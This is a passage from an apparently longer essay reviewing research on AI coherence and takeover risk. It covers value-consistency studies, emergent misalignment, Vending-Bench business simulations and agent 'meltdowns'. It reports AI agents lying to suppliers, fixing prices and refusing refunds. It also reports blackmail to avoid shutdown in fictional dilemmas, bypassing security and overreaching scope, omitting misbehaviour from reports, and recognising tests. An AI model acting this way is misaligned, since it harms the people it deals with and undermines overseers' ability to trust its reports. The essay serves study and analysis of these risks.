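There is a little direct evidence about training. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested a model that calculates a score for each of several slot machines and then picks one. It found that 89% of the model's calculations identified the right machine, but correct calculations don't guarantee correct choices. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a similar test on a small model trained to read research papers. When its reasoning was right, it made the right choice 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary model of similar size. This is weak evidence,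 because the trained model's reasoning was right in only 16.5% of steps.

When a model uses good beliefs poorly, the cause therefore looks more like a gap in training than a lasting limit. Making its beliefs more consistent wouldn't fix this, since a model can ignore consistent beliefs as easily as contradictory ones. Rewarding good results might, because a model that diagnoses a shortage and then orders badly loses reward. Developers can do this for stock control by running the same 26 weeks thousands of times in a simulator. They are much less likely to give a model practice at taking over. Rare emergencies are also hard to practise, so a hospital's agent might correctly report that the warehouse has flooded and still send its next order there.

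## Whether a model's preferences and values hang together

An agent that orders stock badly may lack the skill to achieve its aims, or it may have no settled aims. To look for settled aims, researchers ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and check whether its choices are consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models and concluded that coherent values emerge as models get larger. Much of the later research tests that conclusion.

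### Kayaks, parrots and carbon taxes

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as the model receiving a kayak or a pet parrot, the United States introducing a carbon tax, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked it to answer with the letter of the one it would prefer. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

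They then fitted a random-utility model to the answers. It gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*, and treats every answer as if the language model had drawn a fresh utility for each outcome and picked the higher one. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )*

where *Φ(z)* is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the two means are 1 apart and both variances are 1, then *z* is 1/√2, or 0.71, and the model chooses the better outcome about 76% of the time. If the means are 3 apart, it does so 98% of the time.

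Some sets of choices don't fit any such numbers. Suppose a model usually picks the kayak over a horse, the horse over the parrot, and the parrot over the kayak. The first two choices require the kayak to have a higher mean than the parrot, and the third requires the reverse, so any assignment of means will predict at least one of the three choices wrongly.

If a model chose at random, a quarter of all trios would form a cycle like this. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models', including choices left out of the fitting. Larger models valued a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, closer to the average value of its possible results.

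The low rate of cycles is a little weaker as evidence of coherent preferences than it looks. Nearly anyone would rank the asteroid last, and three outcomes can't form a cycle if one of them always loses. A list with many such easy comparisons will produce few cycles even if the model's closer choices are inconsistent.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, as the takeover argument predicts, but they were generally more averse to outcomes that would give an AI power by force.

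### Order, wording and forced answers

Models sometimes pick the same letter even when the order of the options is swapped. The researchers think this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, rather than a sign of incoherence. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000 and the car in both when it was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders, which turns "always A" into 50–50, also made the utilities fit much better.

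That is good evidence that the letter bias doesn't override everything else, but it doesn't quite establish indifference. Someone exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000 should prefer $4,000 to the car. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders when the choice was between the car and $4,000, its preferences would be incomplete. One proposal for making AI accept shutdown would deliberately give it incomplete preferences.

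The objection about wording was more damaging. A critic who reran the experiment noticed that the question could be about which piece of news the model would rather hear, with no indication that the people in the other option would die. The critic reworded it so that saving 600 people in one group meant that 500 in another group died, and the reverse. With the original wording, the critic's results implied that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as 6.2 American lives. With the new wording, the figure was 1.7. The corresponding ratio for atheists and Christians fell from 5.9 to 1.4.

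The paper's first author replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so their utilities needn't match. He also agreed that the models don't contain a single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. This concession matters because an AI that planned around the value of American lives would need a way to choose among these figures.

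Others objected that a person's forced choice between two strange options may have nothing to do with how they would act in life. The first author replied that stated attitudes can be worrying in themselves, as when someone says they hate people from a certain country. The rankings were also quite stable in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, changing little when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions in the middle of long software logs. So the order of a model's preferences seems fairly robust, but their measured strength depends heavily on how researchers ask about them.

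### Making the better option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar devised a harder test in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). A model that would rather see a forest protected than a museum built should still choose the forest if the protection becomes stronger. If it switches to the museum, its preferences form a cycle, because it prefers the stronger protection to the weaker protection, the weaker protection to the museum, and the museum to the stronger protection.

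They took 100 of the 2025 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. The model then chose between each version and each of the same 30 rival outcomes, 20 times per pair. It should have chosen each version at least as often as the less desirable ones.

When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they agreed with the intended order 97% of the time. But when they compared those versions with a given rival, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences rose without a dip. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1% with reasoning. GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% without reasoning and 58.6% with it, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher in both cases. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 60.0%.

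The test is strict, because a single changed answer out of 20 can produce a dip. If dips were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, a rate of only about 8% per step would give the average score. The sequences mostly rose, and a curve that never falls fitted them closely.

Still, the failures clustered by subject, so random slips don't seem to fully explain them. With reasoning on, the models kept the right order in 89% of sequences about life and species, but in only 39% about personal freedom and 43% about religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models are reproducing real disagreements in their training text. A model trained on both sides of an argument about religious dress may favor one or the other depending on the comparison.

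Reasoning improved all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points. Larger models did not consistently do better, but this may not contradict the 2025 finding, because that study mostly compared very different outcomes. A model can learn that asteroids are worse than parrots, for example, long before it makes consistent trade-offs between freedom and safety.

Numerical answers make contradictions easier to find. If a person would pay $40 for one item and $25 for another, they should be indifferent between keeping the first and swapping it for the second plus $15. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for figures like these about a person, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. The answers are judgements about what somebody else wants, so they are evidence of incoherent beliefs but little evidence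 about the models' own goals.

### What the preferences predict

The 2025 study's one test of behaviour still relied on stated preferences. Models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. Most models more strongly preferred the shorter version of a task when the work was tedious, such as sorting names alphabetically, than when it was creative and of the same length. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Several models strongly favoured options in one position on the page, a bias the researchers removed statistically.

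This is better evidence of a disposition to act than a one-letter answer about world poverty. But the preferences were modest and concerned what the model would do in the next few minutes. A takeover would require a preference about some distant outcome to affect work with no obvious connection to it.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, began by repeating the forced-choice procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, so the basic finding replicated.

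Each model then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. The prompt said that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which was which.

The work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because their work won 76.8% of the time when the prompt simply urged them to try hard. The prize did have some effect, since their work got worse when the prize was funding for something plainly harmful.

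The result counts against treating a consistent ranking as a set of goals that the model works towards, as *Utility Engineering* did when it described coherent utilities as leading to goal-directed behaviour. It doesn't prove that the preferences are unreal, because a human translator who prefers one charity to another might also translate equally well for both.

Preferences do affect answers in less obvious ways. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. In one run, the money would go to the good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then lowered this to 36 million while stating that it was giving its honest best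 estimate.

In another test, the researchers asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the one they had said they preferred. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which is hard to reconcile with the result about essays.

Betley and colleagues say that the biases were often small and that they didn't test models in real high-stakes work. A small bias can still matter if it is always in the same direction. If the hospital's purchasing agent slightly overestimates the reliability of one supplier, the error won't average out over 500 orders a day, and it may not appear in the agent's explanations.

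Asking a model about its preferences can also make it look kinder than it is. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard questionnaires with their choices in strategic games. Models appeared to care more about their partner's payoff and the environment in the questionnaires than in the games. So stated preferences predict some simple choices but are a poor guide to how hard a model will work or how it will treat others in a game.

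### Bad code and bad character

If a model's values form a connected whole, changing one part should affect the rest. An experiment by Jan Betley and other researchers in early 2025 suggested that this can happen. They fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant writing insecure code. The models then began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to questions unrelated to code, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

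The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a few selected questions and about 6% of the time on a wider set. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

The teaching examples also contained insecure code, so the habit of writing it can't be what spread. The more likely cause is what the other examples implied about the assistant, since someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways too.

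On this explanation, a model learns many characters from the text it reads, and fine-tuning makes one of them more likely to appear. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a pattern of internal activity linked to villainous characters was stronger in the misaligned models, and that adjusting it could increase or reduce the misbehaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* puts more weight on another explanation, that the narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. The two explanations are compatible, because weakening the helpful assistant character could let another one appear.

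The change was broad, which suggests a coherent character, but that character seems unstable, since about four in five answers were acceptable even on the selected questions. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being misaligned, someone who asked ten questions would have an 89% chance of getting at least one misaligned answer. A plot that needed ten misaligned answers in a row would succeed about once in ten million attempts. Such a model seems much more likely to cause accidents than to carry out a plot, although one misaligned answer in a conversation may make the next more likely.

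Graham and colleagues' insecure-code model produced conflicting descriptions of itself, which is also consistent with instability. But harmless training examples removed this kind of inconsistency in two other misaligned models, so the instability may disappear with a better training method.

### Teaching good values

Good behaviour seems to spread less easily. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

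The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. The model's rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of these examples.

Another set of examples worked as well with about a twenty-eighth as much text. In these, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The model behaved better when tempted, even though it had never practised resisting temptation itself. It also did best overall on a broader automated audit, whereas practice on the test-like dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues therefore warn that practising on test-like dilemmas can hide a problem without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had that kind of practice,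 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

The team also trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Training on both cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In other experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through further training.

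These results make the insecure-code experiment less strange. Readers can infer little about an assistant's motives from a refusal alone, or about a teacher's character from a security hole in a lesson. In both cases, behaviour spread furthest when the examples implied a motive. The comparison between good and bad training isn't quite fair, though, because a few shocking answers are easy to notice in a model that used to give almost none, while a small general improvement in a well-behaved model is hard to detect.

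Even after the better training, models answered differently when the researchers asked "what does Claude think" than when they asked "what do you think", and Claude Opus 4.5 still did this. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers think that in situations its safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on the text about AIs in its training data, much of which is science fiction.

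Kutasov and colleagues don't think these methods are enough by themselves. They don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encourages that, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover. They also trace the blackmail largely to safety training that consisted mostly of conversations, which had worked for chatbots but didn't carry over well to models that use tools. So a model's good values may still guide it in some settings but not others, such as in conversation but not when it uses tools to run a warehouse.

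### Are goals cohering faster than beliefs?

Models' values are probably less consistent than their probability estimates, although the studies measured different things in different models and allow only a rough comparison. On the probability tests in *Latent Coherence*, the best models were off by less than two percentage points on average. On the value tests in *Incoherent Values?*, even the best model made at least one error in about a fifth of its sequences, and the more capable models weren't reliably better.

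We also have a reason to expect a model's beliefs to become consistent before its values do. Developers reward correct answers, and correct answers can't contradict one another. Developers have less reason to reward a model for ranking religious freedom consistently against public safety, and people don't agree on the ranking. This could change if developers trained models directly for consistent values, which Ajayi and colleagues propose as a way to make models easier to trust.

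To take over, however, an AI would need stable preferences about only a few large matters, such as whether people may change its values, and not about religious freedom. Those preferences would also have to be strong enough for it to carry out a long plan. The larger models in the 2025 study stated roughly this kind of preference. But when Zhou and Ackerman offered models the outcomes they ranked highest, including lives saved, the models didn't even write better essays to get them.

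## Staying on task over a long simulated business

An agent running a business has to keep the same aim for months and remember what it ordered last week. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests this long-run coherence by having language models run a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses.

Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day for its machine. It could search the web, email wholesalers and check its stock and money. A second agent did the physical work of filling the machine, collecting cash and setting prices. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the range of products. Each step is easy, but it is hard to keep doing them all for months.

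A run ended after 2,000 messages, or once the agent had failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock at its wholesale price.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 over five runs, but it finished its worst run with $476. The runner-up, o3-mini, averaged $907 and made money in four of its five runs, compared with three for Sonnet. A person who had never seen the task tried it once, for five hours, and finished with $844. One attempt can't show how much people's results vary, though the person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt even over many attempts.

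### From a late delivery to the FBI

Most of the bad runs began with the same small mistake. A wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that day the agent assumed the goods had arrived. It told the second agent to fill the machine, but the second agent reported that it had no goods to put in. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours.

In its shortest run, Sonnet decided that its business was failing and announced that it had closed the business. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported a "cyber financial crime" to the FBI. It then refused to do any more work, saying the business was dead and at one point citing the laws of physics.

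Claude 3.5 Haiku checked for its goods only once, before they arrived, and believed that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day, first giving 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually one second's notice, and demanded $30,926.50 over a $272.50 order. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its actions instead of carrying them out, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, but later noticed the date on an old email, realised that its goods had arrived and went back to selling.

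At first, these agents' beliefs were more false than contradictory. If Sonnet really had closed the business, anyone still charging it might well have been a thief, and reporting the charges would have made sense. Sonnet's mistake was that it never went back to check its belief that the business was closed, which everything else depended on. By the end it had also stopped pursuing its goal, since nothing it was doing could sell drinks. An agent that breaks down this way over a late delivery would be bad at carrying out a conspiracy.

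### Was a full memory to blame?

The agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of their own history, and had a notepad and two databases for anything older. If they broke down because the 30,000-token window was full, the problem would be easy to fix.

Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model's memory filled with the average day it stopped selling. Across nine models the correlation was only 0.167, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They concluded that growing input could not by itself explain the decline.

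The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling 86 days before its memory filled. Without that model, the same figures give a correlation of about 0.81 for the other eight. The higher correlation doesn't show that a full memory causes breakdowns either, since a model that does little each day will fill its memory later and may also run for more days before it stops selling.

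Other results support their conclusion better. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. The agent could also make the delivery mistake without forgetting anything, just by misreading a recent email. So a full memory is a poor explanation for the meltdowns, though losing old information may have contributed to the slower declines.

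### A whole year without falling apart

*Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' second version of the benchmark, lasts a simulated year and is much harder. Suppliers may overcharge, send something other than what they promised or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Agents get better tools for notes and reminders. Only the final bank balance counts towards the score.

Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515. Gemini 4 Carbon led in November with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

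The best models also now use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas in 2025 every model used its tools much less after about 120 days. Fewer runs end in disaster. Andon Labs gives GPT-6 Astra's score a margin of $1,074 either way. Even if that is only the uncertainty in the average, individual runs would typically fall within about $2,400 of the average, so a run that ended below the starting $500 would be very unusual.

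The balance measures much more than coherence. An agent could keep good records and stick to its plan for a year but still earn little because it haggles badly. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark of the same kind, points out that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

### Profit by bad means

As the agents became steadier, Andon Labs began to find some of them lying to suppliers, withholding refunds and fixing prices. Much of this happened in the Arena, a version in which several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

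Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This matters because models also misremember prices, and a mistaken belief is not deception.

Several cases pass that test easily. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused its request for a lower price. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price.

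| Model | Average balance over a year | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for, but did not fix prices |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, and proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and hid duplicate shipments, but did not fix prices |
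| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing about thirty times |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices and never joined a cartel |

These agents had the coherence that the 2025 agents lacked. An agent has to know the real price to invent one 21% below it. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments, so that it could keep doing so after the original decision had dropped out of its memory.

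TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors and paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games. An agent whose strategy was to agree to high prices and then undercut everyone who kept to them would be expected to break truces, so the broken truces aren't necessarily a sign of wavering.

The agents' ethics were less stable than their interest in profit. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It would not commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. In other simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With so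 few runs, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to collude.

In several models, then, erratic failure gave way to a steady pursuit of profit by bad means. But more capable agents don't always behave this way. GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it made more money than any model in the table that did. Among Claude models the pattern is uneven. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less, while Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and still earned less than Opus 4.7.

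The testers gave each agent its goal by telling it that it would be judged "solely" on its bank balance. The misconduct is therefore evidence about what an agent will do to achieve an assigned goal. It doesn't show that any model had a goal of its own, which is usually a premise of the argument that AI will take over. But it weakens the reassuring idea that an agent will lose track of its task long before its deceptions have a significant combined effect.

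### An agent that recognises the test

Another difficulty is that some models identify the business as a simulation in which nobody is being cheated. Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Its successor, Fable 5.2, recalled reading that every product in the benchmark had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales, and the 2025 paper does include all three. Fable 5.2 also suspected a trap when a supplier closed down.

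Fable 5.2 came twelfth, with $9,628. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more than it needed to for the same goods. 新智元 reports that Andon Labs thinks the model's reluctance to take risks explains only part of the poor result. The model was also partly playing against the examiner, which an outsider looking only at the balance might have mistaken for an inability to run a business.

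This makes the misconduct hard to interpret. A model that lies to a supplier it believes is fictional may be honest with a real one. But a model may also behave better in a test than elsewhere because it expects someone to read the transcript.

Tests with real businesses remove some of this doubt. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up businesses and run them with real money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five, with $1,000 apiece, and ran them for 77 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 lost money. Astra's businesses lost the least, an average of $89, without selling anything. Claude's made 11 sales and lost an average of $203, and Gemini's made one sale and lost an average of $256. Most new businesses would lose money in their first three days, so these results are very weak evidence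 about whether the agents could have stayed coherent for a year.

### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

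A model with an eight-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that would take a person eight hours, so it can't be relied on to do a day's work alone. The model itself may finish such a task in a few minutes or fail within the first minute. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour's worth of work, the model would complete 84% of two-hour tasks, but it would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of about seven minutes or less.

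A longer horizon requires some long-run coherence, because a model that forgets what it is doing can't finish a day's programming. But the horizon also grows when a model knows more or recovers better from its mistakes, and the figure doesn't separate these causes. It also doesn't show whether a model fails consistently. A model could succeed half the time by completing the same half of the tasks on every run, which is perfectly consistent, or by having an even chance on every task, which is as inconsistent as possible.

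Unlike a set of separate tasks, Vending-Bench makes the agent deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions. A bad order in March still takes up space and ties up money in April. Backlund and Petersson chose easy steps so that failures would reflect a loss of coherence more than a lack of skill.

### Able but unreliable

A success rate would be enough to judge an agent if coherence came automatically with ability. Three studies from 2026 tried to separate the two.

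*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, September 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or get two by waiting. At each of 20 steps, a model chose between waiting and eating. The model ate the marshmallow in about one in six of the 84,540 runs. Models gave temptation as the main reason in 43% of the early failures but only 16% of the late ones, in which they wrote more about costs and benefits, or about being tired.

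The researchers also looked for contradictions in the reasons models gave just before eating, and found them in 0.8% of the early failures and 2.8% of the late ones. Contradictions were also more common in text with more words such as "because" and "however", but the correlation was tiny, at 0.04. The researchers counted a text as contradictory if it had one phrase in favour of waiting and another in favour of eating, so some of these texts may only have weighed both sides.

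The study gives weak evidence about today's agents. Its eight models, which included Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, were old or small by late 2026. The researchers also told many of them to play a character, such as a child who craves marshmallows. A model playing that child may be following its instructions when it eats the marshmallow.

*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, August 2026) tests whether an agent works in the same way on *different* tasks. Banerjee and Raichura described each of 9,191 attempts at software repairs by 12 features, such as the number of steps and the share spent searching or editing files. They trained a program to predict success from these features, then worked out how far each feature had raised or lowered each prediction. An agent scores close to 1 if the same features matter in the same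 way in all its attempts, and close to 0 if the attempts share no pattern.

GPT-4o completed 25% of its tasks and scored 0.814 for consistency across tasks. An agent built on Llama 405B completed 26% but scored 0.071. The three Llama agents were more consistent when they repeated a task, scoring 0.31 to 0.35, than across tasks, where they scored below 0.09. Testers who only repeated one task would therefore have overestimated how predictable these agents were on other tasks.

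The size of the gap is somewhat doubtful. GPT-4o made only 116 attempts, and all the Llama agents ran on the same supporting software, which may account for part of the difference. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, all six systems scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the commercial models were no longer distinct from the Llama agents. The result shows that success and consistency can differ, but the tenfold figure depends on how consistency is measured. The models were also old, the newest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025.

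The February study by Rabanser and colleagues covers more recent systems, though it came out before GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. It measures whether agents are consistent from run to run, cope with faults and rewording, and can tell when they are likely to fail. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability hardly improved. One fault the researchers introduced was a tool that fails to respond in time, which is similar to the late delivery that led the vending agents to fail. The steadier results on Vending-Bench 2 suggest that newer models handle such setbacks better, at least in a business they can practise.

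Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a high average.

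## Serious accidents without a misaligned goal

The vending agents' worst runs began with a late delivery, and nobody outside the simulation lost anything. Agents that work on real computers also meet small setbacks all the time, such as missing files, dead links and locked folders. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured how agents respond to them. They call unsafe or harmful behaviour an *accidental meltdown* when it follows an ordinary error and nobody has attacked or tried to trick the agent.

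### What agents do when a file is missing

The researchers gave agents simple office requests, such as summarising a file in two sentences, and arranged for something to go wrong. In four of the seven scenarios, the problem was on the agent's own computer, such as a missing file or one the agent lacked permission to read. In the other three, it was on the web, where a link was dead, a page loaded incompletely or a site refused further requests.

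Each agent consisted of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and keeps it running. The study covered eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in four harnesses, along with a small pilot of Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own harness. Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.9%) included at least one behaviour of medium or high severity, and these runs averaged two each. The behaviours fell into five categories:

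- scope overreach, or searching well beyond what the task called for;
- misleading reports about what the agent had done or found;
- unauthorised contact with other people;
- weakening or bypassing security protections;
- unauthorised access to private information, or disclosure of it.

The agents rarely did any of this when nothing went wrong. In 406 successful runs without an error, the same grading method found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. The grader was a language model, but its labels for the type of behaviour matched those of human experts 96.5% of the time. Its judgments of whether a run contained a meltdown matched those of a second model, from another company, 82% of the time.

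The agents' final reports to the user mentioned only 51% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours. Some of the unreported behaviours were plans the agents never carried out, which a user might not need to hear about. But the reports also omitted 41% of the behaviours that succeeded.

The 64.9% figure depends on which errors the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure how often agents cause serious harm in ordinary work. About 43% of the runs involved the dead link. When a program lacked a component or a web page was incomplete, agents running on GPT-5 produced only ten medium- or high-severity behaviours in 144 runs. Some of the behaviours are also fairly mild. The false claims, most of which came from one harness, include telling the user without good evidence that a file does not exist.

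While setting up the study, however, the researchers asked an agent running on GPT-5.2 to read a file on a colleague's website. The file didn't exist, so the agent searched more and more widely and eventually read a public set of AI safety test questions, some of which asked for help making a bioweapon. OpenAI soon blocked the agent's account, and the university's administration and campus security became involved.

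### More capable models and more thinking

Jha and colleagues divided the five categories into 13 narrower behaviours. Five of the 13 became more common with each newer model, from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and with each larger version of GPT-5.4. These five depend most on skill and creativity, such as wide-ranging searches and getting around restrictions.

If the six models' counts had been in random order, each behaviour would have had about a 1 in 72 chance of showing this pattern. It is therefore hard to attribute to luck that five of the 13 behaviours showed it. But an agent that does one of these things often does another, so the five aren't independent pieces of evidence. The researchers also say that they had few runs for each model other than GPT-5.

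The researchers ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort and found meltdowns at every level, with no reduction at the higher ones. This suggests that meltdowns aren't mostly careless slips, since a model that thinks for longer has more chances to notice them.

In the pilot, 53 of Opus 4.8's 80 runs contained a meltdown. Half the runs used a setting that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal. Those runs succeeded more often than the ordinary runs, but they also contained more medium- or high-severity behaviours (52, compared with 39). Opus 4.8 left 32% of these behaviours out of its reports, but was still more honest than the other models.

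### Incoherence or stubbornness?

Most of the evidence suggests that agents in a meltdown are stubbornly pursuing their task, though they look erratic to a user who asked for a two-sentence summary and finds that the agent has tried to email a stranger. The errors made runs two to three times as long, and runs with meltdowns were longer than runs without them. Unlike the vending agent that lost its goal, closed its business and wrote to the FBI, these agents mostly kept their goal and tried one way after another to reach it.

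The measure of error-incoherence gives a similar answer. Suppose an agent misbehaves with probability *p* each time it meets an error, and score a run as 1 if it misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't. The right answer is always 0, so

*bias² = p², variance = p(1 − p), error = p, error-incoherence = 1 − p*

With *p* = 0.649, the error-incoherence is 0.35. It would be lower if some errors nearly always caused a meltdown and others rarely did. So at least 65% of the error counts as bias, although this calculation treats every kind of meltdown as the same mistake.

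Some evidence also points to incoherence. GPT-5 misbehaved in different ways in different harnesses. One harness accounted for 58% of its unauthorised contacts and another for 85% of its false claims, which suggests that the model has no consistent way of handling obstacles. Some of the agents' beliefs were also poorly founded. One agent received an ordinary web page instead of the data it had requested, treated the page as the data, and reported meaningless findings.

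On the whole, though, the agents' goals were coherent but too narrow. Someone who asks for a file to be summarised also wants the agent to keep passwords private and leave strangers alone, but doesn't think to mention it. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he cares about things besides money. Once the file was hard to get, many of these agents acted as if nothing else mattered. Their behaviour also illustrates instrumental convergence on a small scale, since wider access helps with almost any blocked task.

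So if every supplier's website works during a trial, the hospital will learn almost nothing about what its purchasing agent will do when one goes down.

### Unintended actions on real websites

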